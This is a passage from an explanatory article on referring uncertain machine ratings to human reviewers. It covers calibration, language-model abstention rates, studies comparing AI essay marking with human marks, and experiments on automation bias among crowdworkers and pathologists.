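The best rule is then to refer an item when a person is more likely than the machine to be right about it. Suppose a machine has a 60 per cent chance of scoring one essay correctly and an 85 per cent chance of scoring another correctly, while a teacher's chances are 55 and 99 per cent. Chow's rule, with c at 0.2, refers the first essay and keeps the second. Learning to defer keeps the first and refers the second, which reduces the expected number of errors from 0.60 to 0.41.

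The drawback is that the developer needs more data, both people's ordinary verdicts on many items and a more reliable reference standard to check them against. A call centre that stores one evaluator's score per call has the verdicts but no reference standard. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset made for research on learning to defer, uses simulated experts, some of whom tend to agree with the machine.

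Human review may sometimes help more on items that look safe than on borderline ones. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the machine judges a post only by its type, while a reviewer can see how harmful the post itself is. When a type is borderline but its posts vary little in harm, a mistake about any one of them does little damage. But a type that looks safe on average can include a few very harmful posts, which a reviewer could catch.

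### What referral does to the number of errors

Suppose a machine rates 10,000 items and gets 500 wrong. The organisation refers the 1,000 items with the lowest confidence scores to people, and these contain 300 of the errors. Coverage, the share of items left to the machine, is 90 per cent. The error rate is 5 per cent across all items but 2.2 per cent among those left to the machine (200 in 9,000).

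Even perfect reviewers would leave the 200 errors in items that nobody reviews. Reviewers who are 85 per cent accurate will get 150 of the 1,000 referred items wrong, which brings the total to 350 errors. Reviewers who are 70 per cent accurate will get 300 wrong, as many as the machine did, so the organisation will have paid for 1,000 reviews without reducing the number of errors.

Which items are referred matters a great deal. If the organisation had referred 1,000 items at random, they would have contained only about 50 machine errors. Reviewers who are 85 per cent accurate would have replaced those with 150 of their own, raising the total number of errors to 600.

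Referring more items to reviewers can also make the results less accurate. Suppose the next 1,000 items in order of confidence contain 80 of the remaining errors, and reviewers are no more accurate on them than on the first 1,000.

| Items referred | Errors in items kept | Error rate of items kept | Total errors, reviewers 85% accurate | Total errors, reviewers 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
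| 0 | 500 | 5.0% | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2.2% | 350 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 120 | 1.5% | 420 | 720 |

The machine's accuracy on the items it keeps improves with every referral, but the total number of errors rises again. The second 1,000 referrals would reduce errors only if reviewers were more than 92 per cent accurate on them. A vendor that advertises only accuracy on the items its machine keeps can therefore raise that figure by sending more work to the customer's staff.

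Researchers often draw this trade-off as an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the items the machine keeps against the share it refers. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) notes that if a machine learned when to decline as part of its training, developers may have to retrain it for every point on the curve. The curve leaves out the reviewers' mistakes, so it can't show where referral stops being worthwhile.

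### Calibration

Chow's rule assumes that the machine's confidence is a known, true probability. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in real problems the true probabilities are usually unknown, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off. A machine is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right on 80 per cent of the items it rates with 80 per cent confidence. If a machine is right only 75 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence, a cut-off of 80 per cent will let through items that should go to a person.

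To check calibration, developers can group human-rated items by the machine's confidence and measure its accuracy in each group. They can then correct the confidence values, for example by treating 90 per cent as 75 if the machine was right on only 75 per cent of those items. Language models often need this correction. Choi and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence was badly wrong in many cases.

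Calibration isn't enough on its own. The machine's confidence also has to be lower on the items it gets wrong. A machine that was right on 95 per cent of the 10,000 items and reported 95 per cent confidence on every one would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help the organisation choose which items to refer. A machine that overstates its confidence on every item may still rank the items correctly. The organisation can then refer the 1,000 items with the lowest confidence, although a cut-off of 80 per cent would refer too few.

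Unfamiliar items are harder to handle, because a machine is calibrated only for the kinds of item it has been checked on. A typical classifier divides its probability among the categories its makers supplied, which may not include "something else". If a plant starts using a new component, the machine assigns each joint to the known category it most resembles. It may do so with high confidence, because the calculation doesn't necessarily account for how much the new joint differs from the training examples.

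An overall calibration check can easily miss a new kind of item on which the machine is confident but often wrong. Suppose a machine reports 98 per cent confidence on 5,000 items, and 100 of those are of a new kind on which it makes 60 mistakes. If it is right about 98 per cent of the others, its accuracy on the whole group is still 96.8 per cent. That is close enough to the reported confidence to look tolerable, although the machine is wrong about most of the new items and refers none of them to people.

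A fixed rule for referring cases to people can help if it tests directly for unfamiliarity, as Texas does when it refers essays with many words that are new to the engine. Keeping the same confidence cut-off may achieve little when data change over time. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) reports that a fixed threshold did not significantly improve performance in early attempts to use a reject option on such data.

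### How often language models guess

An employer who uses a language model as a rater can tell it to say when it cannot decide, but the model may not do so. The best current evidence comes from factual questions, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a "hallucination rate". Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50 per cent therefore means that the model answered wrongly on half the questions it failed to get right, not that half its answers were wrong.

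In late October 2026, the lowest rates were 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

The most accurate model is not necessarily the best at abstaining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the October results, at 68 per cent. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly, or roughly 70 per cent of those it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, and the same arithmetic gives about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, Carbon answered fewer than two thirds of the questions and got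 about 7 per cent of those wrong, while Fable 5.1 answered about 90 per cent and got nearly a quarter of those wrong. If people handled the questions a model declined, Carbon would leave them far more work than Fable 5.1 but make far fewer mistakes.

Developers have lowered these rates quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that Google's leading model at the time had a rate of 88 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The firm changed the question set in October, so older and newer figures are not strictly comparable, but new questions alone are unlikely to explain a drop from 88 per cent to 4 per cent.

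In these tests, models answer factual questions from memory, whereas a model that scores calls is given the transcript, so the rates don't carry over to rating work. The results still suggest that a buyer should test separately whether a model declines when it should, using items that have no clear answer or that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Why referred items are hard for people too

Items that a machine rates with low confidence are often hard for people too. Many of the answers that the Texas engine refers lie between two score points, where two trained scorers might well disagree. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on referrals. Suppose reviewers are 98 per cent accurate on 9,000 easy items and 70 per cent accurate on 1,000 hard ones. A test on a random sample would put their accuracy at about 95 per cent. But if the machine refers the hard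 items, and is also right on about 70 per cent of them, the reviews will not improve accuracy.

People have an advantage when they can get information that the machine can't. An operator can pick up a board and tilt it to the light, and a moderator may know that an alarming phrase is a joke between friends. An evaluator who reads the same transcript as the machine and applies the same vague rubric has much less to add. If the evaluator also sees the machine's verdict, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong, may reduce the advantage further.

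Much of the theory assumes that this problem doesn't exist. Lykouris and Weng, for example, assume that reviewers always find out whether a post is harmful. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) is more realistic in one respect, because it lets reviewers' accuracy change as their work accumulates. Its method takes into account how much they have already done, and is designed to maximise accuracy while keeping their workload between a lower and an upper limit. In the 10,000-item example, if tiredness reduced reviewers' average accuracy from 85 to 80 per cent, total errors would rise from 350 to 400. Sending more items to the same staff can therefore reduce their accuracy on all the items they review, not just the extra ones.

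### When there are too few reviewers

Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is 4 million posts per reviewer, or about seven a second for someone working 160 hours a month. At that scale, the number of posts people can check depends largely on the number of reviewers, however serious a mistake would be.

Smaller operations have the same difficulty on busy days. If each review takes three minutes, eight people reviewing for seven hours each can handle 1,120 referrals a day. If two of them are ill, the other six can handle only 840, so with 1,000 referrals arriving daily, the backlog grows by 160 a day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets limits for each batch of work, such as a day's, because a workload that is manageable over a month may still be too much on a particular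 day.

Long queues form well before reviewers are fully busy, so a manager who plans to use almost all of their time should expect long delays. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer and items arriving at random, the average wait is four times the average length of a review when the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, nine times at 90 per cent and nineteen times at 95 per cent.

The quickest way to shorten the review queue is to raise the bar for referral, so that only the most doubtful items reach a person. The extra errors are then in items that nobody checks. In terms of Chow's rule, the manager has increased c, the penalty for referring an item, because reviewers' time is scarce, although a wrong verdict does as much harm as before.

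Lykouris and Weng propose continuously adjusting which posts are referred to people. Their method estimates the harm of leaving a post to the machine and compares it with the delay that another referral would cause, based on how many similar posts are already waiting. When reviewers are busy, it refers only posts where a review would prevent a lot of harm, and when they have spare time, it also refers less doubtful posts. In their simulations, it did substantially better than methods that ignored the queue. They also proved that its average loss, compared with an ideal policy under the same staffing limits, grows at most with the square root of the longest time a post stays relevant. With only machines or only people, the loss can grow in direct proportion to that time.

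Some items will still arrive when no reviewer is free. One option is to make them wait, which in a factory takes little more than shelf space but may leave a pupil without a result. Waiting can also leave the machine's decision in place. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the machine decides at once whether to keep or remove each post, even one that it also sends for review. If the post stops being relevant before a reviewer reaches it, only the machine's decision has any effect.

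Another option is to give referrals that nobody reviews a default score, either the machine's doubtful verdict or a fixed mark. Suppose reviewers reach only 600 of the 1,000 referrals, and the other 400 contain 120 machine errors. If the machine's verdicts stand, there are 410 errors: 200 in the items it kept, 90 made by reviewers and 120 in the unreviewed referrals. A fixed middle mark for every unread essay would treat good and bad work alike, and would look like an ordinary score in the records unless the system labelled it.

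The third option is automatic rejection. If 240 of the 400 unreviewed items are sound, rejecting all 400 produces 240 false rejects and a total of 530 errors, more than the machine would have made with no referral. But it also prevents any false accepts among the 400. That may justify the false rejects for a car's brake parts, but automatic rejection is hard to defend for an insurance claim, where the claimant would lose money because the insurer had too few staff.

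### Whether referral makes a machine safe to use

Errors can remain in the cases that no one reviews, despite assurances from vendors and employers that a human reviews the uncertain ones. In the example, referring cases to reviewers who are 85 per cent accurate removes 30 per cent of the errors, a substantial gain, but 200 of the remaining 350 are in items on which the machine was relatively confident. For the error rate among the 9,000 kept items to fall to 1 per cent, the least confident tenth would have to contain 410 of the 500 errors. That may be possible on a narrow task that rarely changes, such as inspecting one board design under fixed lighting. It is much less likely in content moderation, where people keep finding new ways to break the rules.

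Whether the remaining errors are acceptable depends on the harm they cause. A carcass graded slightly too high costs a buyer some money, while a missed fault in a medical device could injure someone. If accepting a single faulty item could be disastrous, it is not enough to refer only low-confidence ratings to a person, because a faulty item can be accepted with high confidence. A fixed rule that sends every item of that kind to a person is safer, provided people are good at finding the fault.

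Referral makes a machine safe enough only if the reviewers do better than the machine on the referred items, and the organisation should measure whether they do. It also needs enough reviewers for its busiest periods, and a fallback with an acceptable level of error for when no reviewer is free. Most importantly, the machine's error rate on the items it handles without referral must be tolerable. The organisation can establish this only by auditing a random sample of those items, and it must repeat the audit when the items change.

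Reviewers' decisions alone won't correct the mistakes the machine makes with high confidence. If developers retrain it only on referred items, it learns mostly about cases it had already rated as uncertain. Lykouris and Weng propose sending reviewers some posts mainly to collect training data, even when the post alone would not justify a review. They give these posts priority but allow only one in the queue at a time, so that collecting training data does not use up the reviewers' time.

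## Tests of machine scores against human scores

An organisation that leaves most decisions to a machine needs evidence that the machine's ratings resemble those of competent people. The usual test is to have both rate the same items. Student essays suit this test because schools and universities already hold many that people have marked. In some tests, models agree with examiners better than two examiners agree with each other, while in others they can barely tell a strong essay from a weak one.

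### The OpRaise study

OpRaise, a project led by the University of Cambridge, ran one of the most careful recent tests. Its *AI in University Assessment* presents the results for universities, and *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed statistics.

The project collected 761 psychology essays that 125 student volunteers at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan had written for coursework or exams between 2022 and 2025. University staff had already marked the essays out of 100. In March 2026 the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash mark them again, without showing the models any marked examples. Privacy rules and access limits restricted the choice of models, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

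The researchers first tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the essays. The prompts differed in how much of the marking criteria they contained and in what they told the model about the usual spread of marks. Some asked the model to mark the essay directly, some to mark it criterion by criterion, and some to choose a degree band before a mark. (In Britain a First starts at 70, an upper second at 60, a lower second at 50 and a Third at 40.) Each model then used the prompt that had worked best for it. The report gives these figures for a weighted average of the three models' marks.

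| University | Essays | Same degree band as human marker | Average gap in marks | Quadratic weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The rank correlation shows how similarly the people and the models ordered the essays, with 1 meaning the same order.

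The band figures look worse when compared with a baseline that gives every essay an upper second, a mark in the 60s. In the essays that Corsi and colleagues held back for testing, 53 per cent of the Cambridge marks were in that band, so the baseline would have matched the human band only 10 percentage points less often than the models did. At Manchester Metropolitan, 36 per cent of marks were in the 60s, so the baseline would have done about as well as the models. Unlike the baseline, however, the models put the essays in a rough order.

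The models' main fault was to give marks too close to the middle of the scale. Essays that people had marked between 60 and 64 came out less than 2 marks too low on average. But essays below 50 got 11.6 marks too many, and First-class essays got 11.9 too few. When human markers put two essays 10 marks apart, the models typically put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart.

Some of this compression would occur even with a perfect machine. Human marks are partly luck, so an essay with a very high mark probably had some good luck, and an accurate second mark would tend to be lower. In the standard theory of test scores, a perfect machine would multiply the differences between human marks by the correlation between two independent human markers. Corsi and colleagues cite published correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 for psychology degrees. Even at 0.47, a 10-mark difference should shrink only to 4.7, so unreliable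 human marks can't explain all of the compression.

The researchers did not find a good way to stop the models from bunching marks in the middle. Some prompts told the models to avoid it, but this did not make any model more accurate and made Claude slightly less so. Adding 3.9 marks to everything Claude awarded cut its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Stretching Claude's marks to match the human spread raised its kappa from 0.39 to 0.49, but also raised the average error to 7.6, because it enlarged Claude's mistakes about individual essays along with the real differences between them. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the stretched marks as closer to human marking, even though they were further, on average, from the marks people had given.

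### A study in which models marked higher

The models in OpRaise marked slightly lower than people on average. In August, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*: AI marked higher than people on average. Times Higher Education based its headline on that result, *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). The study's findings on individual essays are more worrying.

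The researchers chose 50 first-year bioscience essays from one British university to cover a wide range of marks. Two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, marked each essay on seven criteria under four conditions. Some prompts supplied only the rubric, while others also showed the model human marks, with or without the marker's feedback, to teach it the local standard. The human marks averaged 66.1. The models' averages were higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and condition, by up to 7.3 marks, and 3.6 marks lower in the other.

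The compression was even stronger than in OpRaise. By the researchers' calculation, the models would give about 66 marks to an essay that a person marked at 50, and about 67 to one that a person marked at 80. On individual essays, the models' marks were up to 24 below the human mark and up to 21 above it. Such errors largely cancel out in the averages.

The two studies conflict less than their averages suggest. If a model gives nearly everything a mark near some central value, it will look harsh when the human average is above that value and generous when it is below. In OpRaise, the central value was about 61 and the human averages were between 62 and 68. In the bioscience study, the central value changed with the prompt. A university that knew only that a model "marks high" would know very little about how it would mark a particular student.

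### Choosing the better of two essays

No More Marking, a British company, found that language models gave unreliable marks. The company's *Can you find the AI howler?* reports that its early models agreed with teachers in many cases but disagreed in a significant minority, and that the company found some of those marks baffling. It now uses *comparative judgement*, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one. Software combines thousands of these choices into a scale.

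The usual way to build the scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every piece a score and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the two scores. Pieces with equal scores each win half the time, and a piece with a lead of one unit wins 73 per cent of the time. The software looks for the scores that best fit all the choices. A judge never has to decide what a 62 looks like, and has no middle mark to fall back on when unsure.

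There is independent evidence that comparing pairs helps. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, had a small language model score essays by learners of English. Comparing pairs gave a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.633, against 0.021 for direct marking, according to *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026). A better model would presumably gain less, since 0.021 is hardly better than chance. The method also has a good record with human judges. *Comparative Judgement*, by the exam board AQA, cites a review that found reliabilities from 0.73 to 0.99, but AQA also points out that each script gets many judgements, which would make almost any method more reliable.

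No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes a much larger test, with about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils in Years 7 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 14) at 177 secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 choices, and the AI judges agreed with 83 per cent of them. Christodoulou and Wheadon's *The black box of AI assessment* reports that two people agree about 85 per cent of the time on creative writing. Half of the 22,913 disagreements between teachers and AI involved pieces no more than 15 points apart on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700, and only 324 involved gaps of more than 80 points.

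This is good evidence, but 83 per cent agreement means something different here than it would for degree bands, because random choices would match half the teachers' choices. The figure also depends on how many of the pairs were easy. Shibata and Miyamura found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 56 per cent of all pairs in one set of essays, and on 87 per cent when they excluded ties. The comparison with human agreement is therefore more informative than the 83 per cent itself, provided that the people judged equally difficult pairs. The company also says that No More Marking builds its scale from the human and AI choices together, so a teacher's choice is compared with scores that it helped to produce. This probably raises agreement a little.

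No More Marking at first reported that every very large disagreement it reviewed between AI and human judgements was a human mistake, such as a teacher being put off by bad handwriting. Its guide *What to do if you spot an AI error*, updated in March 2026, acknowledges a small number of real AI errors. The AI sometimes transcribes a child's handwriting into better prose than the child wrote, and it can misjudge unusual responses, such as a few lines where the task called for an essay. The company recommends that people make 10 per cent of the judgements, which is enough for a person to see each piece twice.

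No More Marking sells the system and decided for itself which disagreements were human errors. Christodoulou and Wheadon, its director of education and chief executive, end their article by offering schools free credits. An outside body could settle much of the doubt by having new judges reread a random sample of pairs without knowing what the AI or the first teacher chose.

### The reply that people disagree too

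Defenders of machine scoring point out that human markers also disagree, so nobody should expect a machine to match one marker exactly. Their best data come from *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026), which used 32,534 answers to mock versions of GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had marked every answer independently, so the researchers could compare the models with each examiner and the examiners with each other.

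In English, the best model's average agreement with the examiners (kappa) was 0.75, compared with 0.65 between the examiners themselves. In maths the figures were 0.86 and 0.84, and in science 0.74 and 0.69. The models received only the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction. All three researchers work for Medly AI, which set the mock exams. The English result is based on 899 answers to eight questions. Reporting the best model in each subject makes the results look somewhat better, but most of the models the researchers tested in maths and science also marked about as consistently as a second examiner.

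An agreement of 0.75 could still improve, since by the square-root rule for test scores a perfect marker would reach about 0.81 with these examiners. (This is approximate because the rule strictly applies to correlations.) But a school that replaced one examiner with the model might lose no consistency. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* supports the same general point for spoken English, where a single human rater's scores correlated at only 0.62 with a panel's consensus.

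The reply is weaker for OpRaise. Its essays have only one official mark each, so the comparison has to use data from other universities. Corsi and colleagues cite agreement between human markers of 0.47 to 0.93 for compulsory psychology courses, and 0.47 to 0.72 for exam answers that two people marked without seeing each other's marks. The models' rank correlation is well within both ranges at Cambridge (0.65), near the bottom at Nottingham (0.50) and below both at Manchester Metropolitan (0.36), although the same research found lower agreement between people on some optional courses.

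Even Cambridge's result doesn't settle the problem, because correlation doesn't measure whether marks are compressed towards the average. If a machine's marks were all moved halfway towards their average, their correlation with the human marks wouldn't change, but many students who deserved a First would no longer get one. Fully defending the models would require evidence that human markers are also off by 12 marks on average on First-class essays, which none of the cited correlations can provide.

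### Why the results differ

The GCSE and OpRaise tasks were very different. Many GCSE answers are short, and the mark scheme lists what earns each mark, such as a correct method and the number 42. The OpRaise essays came from 87 assignments in 50 courses and tested judgement about research. The GCSE results for English show that models can also mark longer, more subjective work, but the examiners and models all applied one published scheme to a few familiar questions.

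A rubric seems to help when it breaks the work into things a model can look for. In *AutoSCORE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues had one model list the relevant parts of an answer, such as whether it drew a valid conclusion and how many improvements to an experiment it suggested, before a second step turned the list into a score. This mostly improved agreement with human scores, especially on complicated rubrics. In OpRaise, by contrast, the full university rubric helped none of the three models and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. Kay and colleagues suspect that models struggle with rubrics whose levels differ only in words like "good", "excellent" and "outstanding", which experienced markers learn to interpret.

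There is less evidence on training with local scores. In the bioscience study, showing ChatGPT human marks and feedback brought only modest and inconsistent gains. But these were examples in a chat, a far weaker form of training than the Texas engine gets from thousands of human scores on the same questions. The OpRaise results don't apply to engines trained this way, because the OpRaise models had no local examples.

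The quality of the human marks may matter just as much. Corsi and colleagues tested whether the models did worse on Manchester Metropolitan's essays because more of them had very high or low marks. This explained only about an eighth of the difference in average error from Cambridge. Among essays with marks in the 60s, the models were off by 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The models may have been worse at judging the Manchester Metropolitan essays, or the staff there may have marked less consistently. Without a second human mark on each essay, nobody can tell which. Buyers should therefore prefer tests with two independent human marks, as the GCSE study had, and should run one on their own work before relying on anyone else's figures.

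### Length, style and order

OpRaise's report concludes that the models were too sensitive to language and gave higher marks for longer essays, complex sentences and a wide vocabulary. The detailed statistics support this only in part. Features of the writing, together with the student's university, explained 38.5 per cent of the variation in the models' averaged marks and 11.1 per cent of the variation in the human marks. Averaging the models' marks makes such patterns clearer, but the figure was at least 32 per cent for each model alone.

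Length, however, was related to human and machine marks in much the same way. A one-unit rise in a measure combining length and density of information went with 0.98 extra marks from people and 0.84 from the models. The measure explained a larger share of the variation in machine marks, mainly because those marks varied less. Richer vocabulary went with 0.58 extra marks from people and 0.73 from the models. The clearest difference was in sentence complexity, which went with 0.34 extra marks from the models and almost none (0.01) from people.

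gentic.news' *LLMs Show Weak Agreement with Human Essay Graders* (2026), an AI-written summary of another study, reports that models gave short, underdeveloped essays too many marks. This sounds like the reverse of OpRaise's finding, but both can be true. If short essays are usually weak, a model that pulls marks towards the middle will overmark them, even while it gives longer essays more.

Other text a model has read can affect its marks more than style does. In the bioscience study, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 62.5 when it had only the rubric and the essay, and 73.4 when it marked the essays one after another in the same chat, a rise of more than a whole degree band. GPT-4o's average rose from 67.3 to 73.2. The essays and rubric were the same, so the earlier essays in the chat probably affected the later marks, although Kay and colleagues did not test the effect of essay order separately.

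Earlier research cited by Corsi and colleagues found that when a model compares two texts, its choice can also depend on which it reads first. Putting each text first about half the time can largely cancel this out, but it doesn't correct a preference for long texts. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who can we trust?* that a model's comparisons can also be inconsistent (it might prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A), and that a model may judge well on one task and badly on another. Their method gives less weight to unreliable models, and it ranked texts better than simple averaging did. It can infer reliability without human labels, but without them it is unlikely to detect a preference that all the models share.

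Neither the OpRaise study nor the bioscience study tested whether a model favours prose written in its own style. The question matters more as students use the same models to polish their work. If most essays have smooth, complex sentences, a marker that rewards such sentences will be less able to tell the essays apart.

### Repeatability and accuracy

A machine can mark consistently without marking accurately, as it would if it gave every essay 62. When researchers had OpRaise's models mark 100 essays again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99 per cent of the time, Claude 98 per cent and GPT-5.4 84 per cent. The same models undermarked Firsts by about 12 marks. Han and Zheng (2026) also found an AI marker more consistent than human raters and generally more generous, but these findings do not establish whether its scores were any better.

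Consistency also depends on the set-up. OpRaise used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Kay and colleagues used the ordinary ChatGPT website, where repeated overall marks for the same essay had a typical standard deviation of 1.5 marks for GPT-4o and 2.0 for GPT-5.1. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five older models mark 67 Italian psychology essays three times each. The typical agreement between a model's repeated marks was below 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

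Checking a model's scores with a second model is a weaker test than it seems. All three OpRaise models erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of essays, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated. They agreed with each other most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with people. Combining them did not reliably improve on the best single model, but it meant the researchers did not have to guess which model that would be. Two human markers can share a prejudice too, but a university that wants an independent second opinion is better off asking a person than another model.

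### From a test to daily use

Each test compared the machine's marks with human marks. In daily use there are usually no human marks to check against, because the machine is meant to save people that work. A lecturer is also unlikely to try 27 prompts on 153 marked essays before starting, even though Gemini's typical error on the trial essays ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks depending on the prompt. This measure of error gives extra weight to large errors. Companies also update their models, sometimes without telling users, so last year's test results may not apply to the current model.

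Referral would offer limited protection. OpRaise also asked the models how confident they were in each mark, but Corsi and colleagues found the answers so uninformative that they left them out of the analysis. A university could still refer essays on which the models disagree, but it would miss many of the worst errors because the models tended to make those together.

Students may also write differently once they know that a machine will mark their work. Christodoulou says she tried to think of ways to fool No More Marking's judges and found none that would work, but the company still lists proper adversarial testing among its next steps. The OpRaise students wrote for human markers and volunteered their essays afterwards, so their work can't show what happens when a class learns that complex sentences earn marks.

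## Experiments on people who check machine ratings

In the marking tests, people and machines rated the same work separately. But in many workplaces, a person sees the machine's rating first and then decides whether to keep it. To test how well people do this, researchers have given them machine ratings with known mistakes and counted how many they caught.

### Correcting a machine's answers

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 American crowdworkers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it for a particular year and type of emission, "according to the AI", and the worker had to mark the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually chosen the figures, imitating mistakes that language models make on such tables. Experts had already established the right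 answers.

The experiment varied three things at random. Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate tenth. Beck and colleagues then measured performance on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were correct, so a worker who rejected everything would have scored 57 per cent.

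Workers who had to type in a value made fewer corrections. They missed more of the machine's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68 per cent with the extra work and 66 per cent without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors, which is reasonable if missing an error has serious consequences. But the experiment doesn't show that having to type in a value makes checkers less accurate overall. If the machine had been right 95 per cent of the time, the same change in behaviour would probably have raised accuracy, because workers would have had many more correct figures to leave alone.

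Whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no measurable difference, although Beck and colleagues had expected early mistakes to make workers suspicious and early successes to make them trusting. The workers may have already had settled views of AI, or they may have judged each figure separately. But three figures is a short run, and a reviewer at work may see hundreds of correct ratings before the first wrong one. The bonus made no difference either, though it was small and nine in ten workers could not win it.

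Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed it favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptical workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, since nobody can assign attitudes at random. Sceptics also had an advantage in this experiment because most of the figures were wrong. An employer who hired only sceptics to check a very accurate machine might get more false corrections than useful ones.

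The type of error made the most difference to how often workers caught it. They caught 82 per cent of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77 per cent of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of the errors they could spot only by understanding the definitions. On one table the figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular accounting rule, and only 21 per cent of workers got it right. Since no group worked without suggestions, the experiment can't show whether the suggestions helped or hurt.

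### Pathologists with a second opinion from software

Crowdworkers have little at stake and no training in the task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and, two weeks later, with a prediction from a real detection program. The program was very accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the others. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

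The program reduced the average error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25 per cent, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. They counted cases in which an expert working alone gave an estimate on the correct side of the cut-off, then switched to the wrong side after seeing the program's incorrect estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. In 29 other cases, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The program therefore moved experts to the wrong side slightly more often than to the right one, although it made their estimates more accurate on average.

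The 7 per cent is hard to interpret. The rate must be higher among assessments where this kind of error was possible, because in many of the 560 the program was right or the expert had already been wrong. But no group repeated the task without the program, and some experts would have changed their answer on a borderline image anyway. The study counts such a change as automation bias if the program was also wrong.

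The study also measured *anchoring*, the pull of a number one has just seen on one's own estimate. A common measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (machine's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20 per cent, sees the program's estimate of 40 per cent and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average was 0.51 on a version of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the program's had a weight of 0.44.

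Those weights are not necessarily a mistake. If two independent estimates are equally good, it is best to average them, and people typically move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice. More worryingly, experts still moved towards the program's figure, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own first estimate.

The countdown increased the average weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.54. It didn't make automation bias more frequent (19 cases in 280 either way), but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points, which is only suggestive with so few cases. More experienced staff relied on the program less, which protected them from its mistakes but could also lead them to ignore good advice.

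Anchoring can also make different people's mistakes more alike. Beck and colleagues cite work by Fort and Sagot, who found that people make more systematic errors when they correct a machine's labels and more random ones when they label from scratch. Two reviewers who saw the same wrong suggestion may therefore agree and both be wrong. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) report in *Too Much of the Same* that Bondi and colleagues found anchoring even on items that a machine had referred to people because its prediction was uncertain.

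### Experts on familiar work
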